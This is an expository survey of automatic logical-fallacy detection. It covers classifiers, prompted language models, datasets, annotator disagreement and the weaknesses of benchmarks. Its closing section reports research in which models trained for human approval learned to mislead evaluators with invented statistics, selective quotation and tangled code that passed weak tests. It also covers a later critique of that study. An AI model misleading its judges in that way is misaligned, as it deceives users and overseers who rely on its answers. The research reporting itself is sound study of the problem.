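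1. The program splits the comment into words and parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers.
2. The model's layers adjust each list according to the words around it, so that the numbers for "both" come to reflect the two cars.
3. A final layer converts the result into one score for each label.
4. The program turns the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable label.

A classifier converts each label's score, s, into a probability by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over all the labels. Suppose the labels are eight fallacy types and "none", and the classifier gives "hasty generalisation" a score of 3, "none" a score of 2 and the other seven labels 0. The probabilities are 58% for "hasty generalisation", 21% for "none" and about 3% for each of the others. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make the correct labels more probable. The algorithm receives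 the label for each example but not the reason for that label.

Some detectors find and name fallacies in one step, using "none" as the label for sound passages. Others use a cascade, in which one classifier separates fallacious passages from sound ones and another names the fallacies. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) tested both designs in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*. In a cascade, the mistakes of the two classifiers add up. If the first catches 78% of fallacies and the second correctly names 86% of those, the cascade correctly names only 67% of all fallacies.

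### A prompted language model

A large language model can do the same job without further training. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an instruction to detect a fallacy and a list of permitted labels, followed by the text and the word "Label:". The model then continued the prompt with its answer, which for the Honda comment should be "hasty generalisation". Models don't always use a label from the list, so researchers need a rule for interpreting their answers. Helwe and colleagues accepted any output that contained all or part of the correct fallacy's name.

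*Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024) compares more elaborate prompts. Some supply definitions of the fallacies or ask the model to write them. Others tell the model to analyse the text or extract the premises and conclusion before choosing a label. Extraction makes the fault in the Honda comment easier to see, because the conclusion is about a brand but the premises are only about a few cars.

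Prompting can also fail badly. The organisers of the Touché competition entered a simple language-model baseline that flagged 77% of the fallacious arguments and 77% of the sound ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between the two. On the task of naming the fallacy, it labelled about 100 of 115 fallacious arguments "slippery slope". In the same competition, runs with the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 did as well as a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

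### Where the examples come from

The table describes the main datasets. It includes a 2021 Reddit collection by Sahai, Balalau and Horincar because MAFALDA and Touché both reuse it.

| Dataset | Who wrote the text | Where the labels come from | Types | Sound arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (2021) | Reddit users | Crowd workers, checking for one fallacy at a time | 8 | Yes |
| LOGIC (2022) | Authors of quizzes and other teaching material | Researchers, who sorted the examples into types | 13 | None |
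| US presidential debates (2022 onwards) | Candidates | Annotators reading transcripts | 6 | Only in some versions |
| MAFALDA (2023) | Mostly Reddit users, with some LOGIC and debate texts | The researchers themselves | Over 20 | 63 of 200 texts |
| CoCoLoFa (2024) | Crowd workers helped by a language model | The type each writer was told to produce | 8 | Yes |
| Touché (2026) | Reddit users, with rewriting by Claude Opus 4.6 | The Reddit collection | 8 | 473, chosen to resemble fallacies |

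Jin and colleagues' LOGIC has 2,449 short examples of fallacies and a companion set of 1,079 from news articles about climate change. The short examples are easy to analyse because they were written to illustrate fallacies. But LOGIC has no sound arguments, so it can test only classification. To test detection, researchers have to add sound examples from elsewhere. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) takes them from a collection of sentence pairs made for a different task. A detector might then tell the sound examples from the fallacies by their style.

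CoCoLoFa is a dataset of comments on news articles. *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* (2024) introduced it as a step towards detecting fallacies "in the wild". Its labels depend on the comment writers having followed instructions, which they did not always do. According to *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, experts judged 12 of 237 comments to be "fallacy-like but valid".

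The debate transcripts contain real persuasion by skilled speakers. The version in *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 debates from 1960 to 2020 and has 2,744 labelled fallacies, of which 58% are appeals to emotion and 3% are slogans. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that added audio recordings. The competition's detection task has 18,925 items, most of them without a fallacy.

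### How far annotators agree

Helwe and colleagues report annotator agreement of 0.46 to 0.60 (where 1 is perfect) for the debates and about 0.5 for the Reddit collection. Annotators who looked only for personal attacks, in a separate set of Reddit comments, reached 0.79. Several teams had their annotators discuss disagreements until they settled on one label, so people who use the data can't see where the annotators disagreed.

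MAFALDA allows more than one correct label for a passage. To build it, Helwe and colleagues relabelled 200 texts from scratch, which took 130 person-hours. One text argues that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will win the next. An annotator could say that the first win does nothing to cause the second, or that it helps but isn't enough, and either label counts as correct. The relabelling also found fallacies in some Reddit comments that the original dataset listed as sound. Crowd workers had missed them because they checked each comment for only one type of fallacy.

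Even with this tolerance, four people who annotated 20 of the texts had an average F1 of 0.75 for finding fallacious passages, but only 0.19 when they also had to give the exact type. GPT-3.5, the best of 13 models in 2023, scored 0.63 and 0.14 on the full set. The model scores are old, but the human scores still show how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) presents Faina, a set of Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts labelled the fallacies in the posts and discussed their labels over several rounds to remove mistakes, but kept their genuine disagreements. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition that used these posts and scored each detector against both experts' labels. This scoring penalises a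 detector less for agreeing with only one expert than if the organisers had arbitrarily chosen the other's labels as the truth.

### The Touché competition

Touché is an annual series of competitions on argumentation. Its 2026 fallacy competition had three parts: detecting fallacies, naming them, and sorting sound arguments by their purpose and the kind of support they use. The organisers chose each sound argument because it resembled a particular fallacy, as a good appeal to an expert resembles a bad appeal to authority.

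Reddit comments often make no sense without the conversation around them, so the organisers prepared two versions of each. The "base" version adds whatever a reader needs from the thread's title and the comment being answered. The "enhanced" version is a further rewrite by Claude Opus 4.6. According to Touché's instructions for participants, this rewrite makes the faulty reasoning in a fallacious comment "more explicit and central". The enhanced Honda comment says that two bad cars are all the proof anyone needs and that every Honda is the same.

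The best macro F1 scores for detection were 0.807 on base text and 0.957 on enhanced text. Macro F1 averages the F1 for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A program that counts words and ignores their order scored 0.884 on the enhanced text, well above the best system on the base text. Someone must already know whether a comment is fallacious to write its enhanced version. A detector won't have an enhanced version of a new argument, so the base scores are the relevant ones.

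The best base system caught 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments. Judging by its name, "llm-court-01", it may use a mock trial. The organisers also tried that design, with language models acting as opposing advocates, and their system scored 0.704. The top system was 5.6 points ahead of the next. The published recall figures are consistent with a test set of 115 fallacious and 118 sound arguments, so chance alone could move a score by about five points either way.

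### Why the scores cannot be compared

The table gives recent results for several datasets, with one from 2023 for MAFALDA.

| System | Dataset | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-court-01 | Touché, base text | Detect | Macro F1 0.807 |
| UZHCL's st2-base | Touché, base text | Name one of 8 types | Macro F1 0.859 |
| ModernBERT | CoCoLoFa | Name one of 8 types, or none | Accuracy 81% |
| GPT-4o with added patterns | LOGIC | Name one of 13 types | Accuracy 73% |
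| MultiFusion BERT | Presidential debates | Mark the words and name one of 6 types | Macro F1 0.739 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | MAFALDA | Mark the sentences and name one of over 20 types | F1 0.138 |

The debate and Reddit results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that fallacies are harder to detect in debates. The debate system has to find the words that make up a fallacy in a transcript, while the Touché system gives one verdict on a prepared passage. The systems also choose among different numbers of labels, and the datasets may define a label such as "appeal to authority" differently. The measures differ too, and can give the same program very different scores. On CoCoLoFa, a program that always gives the most common answer would be right 40% of the time, but its macro F1 would be close to zero.

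A detector's score on one dataset is also a poor guide to its score on another. In *Distinguishing Logical Fallacies from Valid Arguments*, Nowak, Caudéran and colleagues trained several classifiers on a mixture of LOGIC and arguments from the debating website Kialo. The best classifier was right about 89% of the time on held-back examples from the same mixture. When the team excluded every argument about climate change from the training data and tested the classifiers on those arguments, accuracy fell to between 57% and 62%. Since 60% of these arguments were fallacious, a program that called everything a fallacy would have done about as well.

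Additional training can make detectors more robust. Singh (2026) trained a detector on CoCoLoFa that had a false-positive rate of 64% on 300 examples from Reddit. Adding 703 pairs of arguments to its training data, each with a sound argument and a minimally different fallacious one, cut that rate to 26.7%. The score on CoCoLoFa rose by only 0.4%, so testing on that dataset alone would not have revealed the improvement. It is unclear whether any of these scores measure how well a detector identifies bad reasoning.

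### Adding structure to the argument

Many researchers have tried to improve detectors by making them analyze an argument's structure before naming a fallacy. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) does this with patterns taken from examples. One model explained why each training example in the LOGIC dataset was fallacious. Another used the explanations to write about three to six patterns for each label, such as asserting that something is true because nobody has disproved it. The researchers then added the patterns to the detector's prompt.

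GPT-4o labelled 62.7% of the test examples correctly when given only the names of the fallacies. Adding standard logical forms from a website about fallacies raised this to 65.4%, and adding the extracted patterns raised it to 73.2%. Some of the gain probably comes from learning LOGIC's labelling conventions. For example, the name "intentional fallacy" doesn't suggest that the label covers "no true Scotsman", but one of the patterns describes that move. However, Papadopulos and colleagues report that the patterns were useful on Reddit comments and presidential debates, which have different labels.

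*Flee the Flaw* (2024) instead used 20 human-written templates, which cover only four types of fallacy. Annotators filled in the templates' slots for 400 LOGIC arguments, with an agreement of 0.54, and language models did poorly on the same task. In Papadopulos and colleagues' tests, the extracted patterns beat an approach based on these templates by an average of 10.7 points.

*Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) adds a counterargument, an explanation and the goal of the argument to the prompt. For the Honda comment, the counterargument might be that two cars could easily be exceptions, and the goal is to put a buyer off the brand. The counterargument seems useful here because it draws attention to the missing evidence. But a model can also write a counterargument to a sound argument, so the detector still has to judge whether the objection succeeds. The method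 also ranks these prompts by the model's confidence. The paper tested it on five datasets covering 29 types of fallacy, and Papadopulos and colleagues report that explanations helped most.

*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* describes a stricter approach that translates an argument into formal logic so a program can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. This works well for detecting arguments that reverse an "if … then" statement, but it would reject any generalisation from examples, however many examples there are.

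Walton's critical questions avoid this problem because they test whether the support is adequate for the kind of argument. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence list three for an attack on someone's character:

- How good is the evidence for the accusation?
- Is the person's character relevant to this discussion?
- Does the speaker want the audience to reject the person's argument outright, or only to give it less weight?

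A detector proposed in 2025 has two stages. One model identifies the argumentation scheme, and another answers the scheme's critical questions. For the Honda comment, the first stage should find a generalisation from examples, and the second should check whether the examples are numerous and typical enough. Most of the answer is in the comment, which mentions two cars and dismisses the charts. A claim that someone is corrupt would be harder to check because the evidence lies outside the text. The method also needs more annotated data than classifying arguments with a list of fallacy labels, and an error in the first stage makes the second answer the wrong questions.

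### Repair in DISPUTool 3.0

DISPUTool 3.0 is a public web tool that finds and rewrites fallacies in political debates. Its detector, MultiFusion BERT, labels each word as the beginning of a fallacy, inside one, or outside any. During training, the detector also learns to recognise claims and premises, support and attack relations between statements, and parts of speech. This added structure improves detection modestly, raising macro F1 from 0.709 for BERT alone to 0.739.

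The tool then passes the marked words and the name of the fallacy to Llama 3 8B, which Goffredo and colleagues trained on 747 repaired examples. In one example, a remark that "very divisive, dark things" have been said about Muslims, labelled as an appeal to emotion, becomes a claim that numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern. Some of the human-made repairs only delete words, such as a candidate's statement that he put his career on the line for the future of America.

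Seventeen people rated 15 repairs by the best models on a scale of 1 to 5. The repairs averaged 4.17 for suitability, but the resulting arguments averaged 3.76 for how logical and persuasive they were. This gap is unsurprising, because removing emotional words doesn't supply a missing reason. The repair model's training examples are all emotional appeals, flag-waving, loaded language or appeals to popular opinion, but the detector also flags personal attacks, false causes and slippery slopes. Goffredo and colleagues warn that the repair model may not work on types it was not trained on.

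A repair can also mislead readers about the speaker. The calmer version of the Honda comment might make its writer look more careful than he was. Anyone using such a tool to study a debate should therefore show the original next to the repair.

### Tactics without labels

The table shows which of the tactics in earlier sections have a label in LOGIC, MAFALDA, CoCoLoFa, the debate datasets or Touché.

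| Tactic | Datasets with a label for it |
|---|---|
| Bad appeal to authority | All five |
| Hasty generalisation, false dilemma | All except the debates |
| Personal attack | LOGIC, MAFALDA, debates |
| Equivocation, straw man, circular reasoning | LOGIC, MAFALDA |
| Burden shifting, no true Scotsman | LOGIC only, under "intentional fallacy" |
| Motte-and-bailey | None |
| Definitional regress | None |
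| Obfuscated argument | None |

Burden shifting is easy to miss even in LOGIC. Papadopulos and colleagues' method at first produced no pattern for it, apparently because the name "intentional fallacy" steered the model towards arguments about intentions. They had to pick out the burden-shifting examples by hand and run the method again. MAFALDA dropped the label because it was too vague.

Adding labels for the missing tactics would not be enough, because the datasets attach each label to a single passage. Touché reduces an argument to a claim and its supports. When the manager asks for evidence and the model replies that nobody has shown that output falls, this format records the reply as a claim with one weak support. It omits her request, which is what made the reply an evasion.

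MAFALDA's format marks each fallacy as an unbroken run of sentences. A run that covered a whole motte-and-bailey argument would also include the other person's objections, and it would not show which statement the speaker had withdrawn.

Longer inputs only partly help detectors find tactics spread over several turns. MM-ArgFallacy2025 lets detectors use the earlier sentences of a debate, but they still have to label one sentence at a time. To capture these tactics, annotators would have to label the links between statements, such as "answers", "withdraws" or "repeats without new support". DISPUTool already has a model that labels pairs of statements as supporting each other, attacking each other or unrelated, with a macro F1 of 0.69. None of those labels shows that a speaker has given up a claim, so a detector would also need to track which claims each speaker is committed to.

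## Whether detectors recognise faulty reasoning or only its form

A detector can score well on most fallacy datasets without judging whether any argument is good. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, from September 2026, argues that existing detectors do this. According to the paper, the benchmarks reward a detector for recognising an argumentation scheme, such as an appeal to an expert, but almost never test whether it can tell a good use of the scheme from a bad one.

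### What the benchmarks leave out

On Walton's view, a fallacy uses the same pattern of inference as many sound arguments. Citing a climatologist on global warming and citing a talk-show host are both appeals to expert opinion, but the talk-show host isn't an expert. If a dataset contains only bad appeals of this kind, a detector that flags every appeal to expert opinion will score the same as one that flags only the bad ones.

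Two annotators read 183 passages that four benchmarks count as free of fallacies, to find out how often datasets include legitimate appeals. One of the benchmarks, Argotario, comes from an online game about fallacies.

| Benchmark | Passages read | Sound arguments on a scheme that a fallacy label covers | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit (2021) | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
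| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

Only three of the 183 were arguments that would distinguish the two rules. The samples are small, and the annotators agreed less about this category than about the others, so the true share could be several times higher, but even then it would be low. When the researchers searched for such arguments and picked 25 promising candidates, the annotators accepted only ten.

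CoCoLoFa's ordinary test results also suggest that detectors are better at naming fallacies than at finding them. When a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa got a fallacy wrong, it labelled it "none" 77% of the time and as a different fallacy 23% of the time. These figures cover only fallacious arguments, so they don't show how the classifier handles sound arguments that use the same schemes. Testing that required someone to write such arguments.

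### Sound arguments written to match

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments for each fallacious comment, on the same topic and in a similar style. One was a matched negative, a sound argument for the same conclusion using the same scheme. The other, the wrong-scheme argument, was meant to be sound but use a different scheme. For the comment that dismissed all Hondas because two had broken down, a matched negative might be based on the repair records of 20,000 cars, and a wrong-scheme argument on the opinion of a mechanic who specialises in Hondas.

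A second model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that did not fit, leaving 655 matched negatives and 738 wrong-scheme arguments. The classifier then labelled each argument with one of CoCoLoFa's eight fallacies or "none". The wrong-scheme arguments serve as a control. A classifier that responds only to polished, machine-written text should flag both kinds, but nothing would lead it to give the original comment's label to one kind and not the other.

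| Text | Flagged as any fallacy | Given the original comment's label |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa's own sound comments | 16.6% | – |
| Matched negatives | 58.9% | About 41% |
| Wrong-scheme arguments | 93.5% | 0.4% |

The classifier labelled 85.9% of the wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used. In the Honda example, it would call the argument from the mechanic an appeal to authority. The paper concludes that the classifier has learned to recognise which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly.

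The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is too strong. Wrong-scheme arguments and matched negatives both use a scheme that the classifier knows, so a classifier that only recognised schemes should name the scheme about equally often in each set. The actual classifier named it in 86% of wrong-scheme arguments and 41% of matched negatives. Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Gemini was instructed to check that a reader would recognise the target type in wrong-scheme arguments, but to vary how it signalled its support in matched negatives. The schemes may therefore have been more obvious in the wrong-scheme arguments, although the paper describes the two sets as differing only in scheme.

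The classifier may also distinguish, though poorly, between good and bad uses of a scheme. Its published accuracy implies that it flags roughly 85% of CoCoLoFa's fallacies, while it flags 59% of the matched negatives.

Bad arguments written by Gemini explain very little of the high rate for matched negatives. Three volunteers who had not seen the classifier's output judged 72 of the matched negatives and found 67 sound. The classifier still flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments that they accepted. Bad arguments could explain more of the result for wrong-scheme arguments, since a separate panel accepted only 31 of 40. Both panels judged from the text alone, so they could not tell whether a survey cited in an argument had taken place.

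The researchers trained another classifier on Reddit comments and tested it on matched negatives written for Reddit. It flagged 5.7% of the dataset's own sound comments and 62.0% of the matched negatives, so an unfamiliar kind of text does not explain the result either.

The evidence from text that people wrote themselves is thinner. The random samples and the deliberate search produced 13 sound arguments using a relevant argument scheme. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged seven of them (54%), compared with 19% of other arguments and 6% of passages that weren't arguments. One of the seven cited the scientific consensus on climate change, which the classifier labelled an appeal to the majority. With only 13 arguments, the true rate at which it flags such arguments could be from about 30% to 77%.

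Touché offers a larger test because its organisers chose sound arguments for their resemblance to fallacies. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of them, compared with 16.3% of ordinary sound Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched negatives for Reddit. It named the fallacy that the argument was supposed to resemble in only 15% of the flagged cases. These results fit the scheme-recognition account badly, though the organisers may have judged resemblance loosely, or the effect may be weaker in arguments that nobody wrote to fit a scheme. In the competition results, Touché (2026) lists a fine-tuned RoBERTa that flagged 19.5% of these sound arguments and 67% of the fallacies.

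### Asking for a name or for a verdict

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tried a small version of this test in 2023. They wrote one sound and one fallacious argument for each of seven schemes. In one pair, a professor of virology says sneezing can spread viruses, and Stephen Hawking says AI could end the human race. In another, someone doubts a student's account of an exam because he has cheated before, and someone doubts a chief executive's sales report because of a drink-driving conviction at college.

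They gave the 14 arguments to GPT-4 and to RoBERTa models they had trained on Reddit comments and presidential debates. Each system either chose from four fallacy names and "none", or answered only "fallacy" or "none".

| System and question | Fallacies caught | Sound arguments flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, name the fallacy | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| RoBERTa, fallacy or none | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
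| GPT-4, name the fallacy | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| GPT-4, fallacy or none | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The RoBERTa model that told apart one of the seven pairs had scored 0.796 on test examples from its own datasets, so Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence could infer little about this ability from a respectable benchmark score. GPT-4 did much better when it didn't have to name the fallacy, and it then made only two mistakes, both on sound attacks on someone's credibility. Seven pairs are too few to measure a rate, but the results suggested that performance depends as much on what a model is asked as on which model is used.

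The 2026 experiment gave a similar result with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B labelled the same set of arguments that the CoCoLoFa classifier had labelled, with no training on any fallacy dataset. The two gap columns show how much more often each model flagged the matched negatives than CoCoLoFa's own sound comments. For the last column, the models were asked only whether the argument contained a logical fallacy, yes or no.

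| Model | CoCoLoFa's sound comments flagged | Matched negatives flagged | Gap when naming a fallacy | Gap when answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 points | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 points | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 points | −25.6 points |

With the yes-or-no prompt, all three models flagged the matched negatives less often than the benchmark's own sound comments. The researchers explain that a model asked to name a fallacy has to find a suitable label, and most of CoCoLoFa's sound comments use no scheme on the list. A yes-or-no question lets the model object to anything. Some of those objections may be correct, because CoCoLoFa has no label for personal attacks or circular reasoning, and a comment that contains one can end up under "none".

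The researchers put more weight on the labels. In all three models, the wrong-scheme arguments received the label for their own scheme 70 to 86 percentage points more often than the label of the original comment. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that wrongly flags an appeal to an expert, and has to pick from eight names, will naturally pick "appeal to authority". The labels show what kind of mistake the model makes, but how often it makes one depends on the prompt.

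These models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for a model that reasons before answering. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three, flagged far fewer matched negatives than Haiku 4.5. The effect also varied by fallacy. For the CoCoLoFa classifier, it was weakest for appeals to nature and false dilemmas, and in Argotario it disappeared for hasty generalisations.

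### Training on nearly identical pairs

If detectors fail because their training data lacks sound arguments that look like fallacies, adding some should help. Singh (2026), who later led the work on matched negatives, tried this in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using 703 sound arguments that GPT-4 had paired with nearly identical fallacious ones. In one pair, both arguments begin "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours", but the sound one concludes that he is probably hungry and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player.

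Singh trained DeBERTa, a classifier similar to RoBERTa, on CoCoLoFa's training data plus the pairs. The test used 150 sound and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which often appear in fallacies.

| Detector | Fallacies caught | Sound arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 84.0% | 64.0% |
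| DeBERTa, with the pairs | 100% | 36.0% |
| DeBERTa, with each pair repeated three times | 95.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple question | 98.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, question with definitions | 98.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simple question | 100% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question with definitions | 98.7% | 18.7% |

The pairs cut false alarms without making the detector miss more fallacies, so it did not simply become more reluctant to flag arguments. The size of the gain may be overstated, because Singh trained each version only once, chose and lightly paraphrased the test arguments, and settled on three repetitions after comparing versions on those same arguments. Singh also writes that the pairs cover CoCoLoFa's eight fallacies, but the examples listed in the paper, including personal attacks and straw men, are not among those eight. Some of the improvement may therefore come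 from teaching the detector about fallacies that CoCoLoFa leaves out.

It is also unclear what the detector learned from the pairs. It could have learned to spot absurd conclusions instead of weak support, since seeing that hunger has no bearing on guitar playing requires no knowledge of evidence. The 40 remaining false alarms also suggest that it may not have been judging support. They included reasonable concerns about who had funded a study, which the detector mistook for personal attacks, and evidence-backed warnings about consequences. Scoring this detector on the matched negatives would be a better test, but neither paper reports doing so.

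The simple prompt asked Llama whether the argument had a logical fallacy. The better prompt asked it to choose between "valid", meaning logically sound reasoning, and "fallacy", meaning flawed reasoning or a logical error. That small change cut the 70-billion-parameter model's false alarms from 74% to 19%, and with the better prompt both Llama models beat DeBERTa. Singh presents DeBERTa as the safer choice because it needs no prompt, but whoever builds a detector normally writes its prompt.

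### Checking the critical questions

A detector given more training examples still has to work out for itself what separates good uses of an argument scheme from bad ones. The two-stage detector in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025) checks the scheme's critical questions instead. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tested each stage separately.

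The first stage had an F1 of 0.99 across 20 schemes on textbook-style arguments written by a language model, but only 0.01 on arguments from real broadcast debates. Merging the schemes into eight groups and training on some of the debate arguments raised the debate score to 0.45. Speakers leave out most of what the textbook pattern spells out. In one example, the premise is that we need to "embed" our successes and the conclusion is that there is still work to do. The researchers classed this as an argument from waste, which warns against throwing away past effort, but few readers would see that without the rest of the discussion.

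In the second stage, a fine-tuned RoBERTa answered critical questions with an F1 of 0.74 when it was also given evidence gathered by human annotators. GPT-4 scored about 0.63 and answered "yes" to more than half of the questions whose correct answer was "no". People also found the questions hard, and their agreement was only 0.42. The system at least shows users which question an argument failed, so they can check the answer.

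### How many flags would be correct

How much a false-positive rate matters depends on how common fallacies are. If p is the share of passages that are fallacious, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = pR ÷ [pR + (1 − p)F]

Suppose that 5% of passages are fallacious and a detector catches 80% of them. Out of 1,000 passages, 50 would be fallacious and the detector would flag 40 of those.

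| False-positive rate | Fallacious passages flagged | Sound passages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% (CoCoLoFa's own sound comments) | 40 | 158 | 20%, or one in five |
| 58.9% (matched negatives) | 40 | 560 | 7%, or one in fifteen |

The 58.9% comes from arguments that one model wrote following a particular set of instructions, so it does not estimate how a detector would perform in use. The second row assumes that every sound passage resembles those arguments. If only a fifth of the sound passages did, and the rest were like CoCoLoFa's, the detector would flag 238 sound passages and about one flag in seven would be correct.

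Even the lower rate is too high for most purposes. For half its flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 40 of the 950 sound passages, a false-positive rate of 4.2%. By contrast, on a test set where half the passages are fallacious, 83% of the flags from the detector in the first row would be correct.

### Where false alarms are tolerable

A writer checking her own draft can tolerate many false alarms because she knows her sources and can dismiss a bad flag in seconds. A detector that only recognises schemes may still be useful to her. If it flags an appeal to an expert, she can ask whether the person is an expert on that subject, which is the right question whether or not the appeal is a fallacy. The tool should therefore label the passage "check this source" rather than "fallacy". Researchers can also use flags to choose passages for people to read, as long as people also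 read a sample of the unflagged passages to see what the detector missed.

False alarms do more damage where nobody reviews each flag, as when a program removes comments or marks down essays. These mistakes would mainly affect people who cite experts, generalise from data or warn about consequences, including those who do it well.

False positives also distort counts of fallacies. At a false-positive rate of 16.6%, a detector would flag about one in six answers from a language model that never argued fallaciously. A model that often cited experts could look worse than one that gave no reasons. If a developer used the detector to penalise fallacies in training, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer citing anyone.

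## Whether training for approval rewards sophistry

Training a model on approval carries the same kind of risk as penalising it with an unreliable detector, because approval depends only partly on good reasoning. The argument that it rewards sophistry runs as follows:

1. Training for approval makes a model more likely to write what its judge approves.
2. Judges approve some wrong answers because of features that a model can learn to produce.
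3. Training finds those features.
4. So training makes the model's wrong answers more convincing, whether or not it makes more of its answers right.

The first premise describes how RLHF and RLAIF work and needs no experiment. Testing the second requires judges' verdicts on answers already known to be right or wrong. In one such test, multimodal judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with an ordinary justification.

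The third premise is harder to establish, because a model can also gain approval by giving more correct answers. Experimenters therefore have to measure correctness before and after training, using a test that was not part of the reward. Training a second model on correctness alone also helps, because it shows whether that model's errors become more convincing too. If the concern is that models mislead people, people have to judge the answers, because a reward model may have different weaknesses from theirs.

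### People judging a model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a test that meets most of these requirements. They looked for what they call "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" because nobody instructed the model to mislead.

In one of the team's tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. Both models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained to imitate people's verdicts on such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming problems, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their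 problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

The team then gave 35 people the passage and three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
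|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were right about as often as before. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both times, so harder problems don't explain the increase. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since people used their full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. With the task-specific reward, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

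These results also bear on whether the trained model's arguments were sophistical, meaning that they helped false claims at least as much as true ones. With the general reward, about half the answers were right both before and after training, so the 7.4-point rise in the error rate implies that acceptance rose about 15 points more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' comments to work out what had misled the evaluators. Before training, the model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it invented statistics that fitted its answer, picked out fragments of the passage that supported it, and defended the same answer throughout. Its causal fallacies also became harder to spot. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators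 relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

When the team rewarded correctness directly, correctness improved and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

A method for detecting bad code from a model's internal activations worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on a model trained for approval.

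### The 2025 re-examination

In 2025, researchers who had hoped to build on this experiment published a critical review of its code. They found that the reward model for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the argument was correct.

The model in training also received very little of each story, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to determine the answer, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as insufficient. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. If a model can't work out the correct answer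 and its reward doesn't depend on it, the model can increase its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The critics suggest this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which people find hard to read.

They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training. The longer input required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B instead of Llama 2 7B. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

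A further run kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the improvement. But unlike in the run with the original code, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts had therefore removed that pattern, but the critics did not test the two separately.

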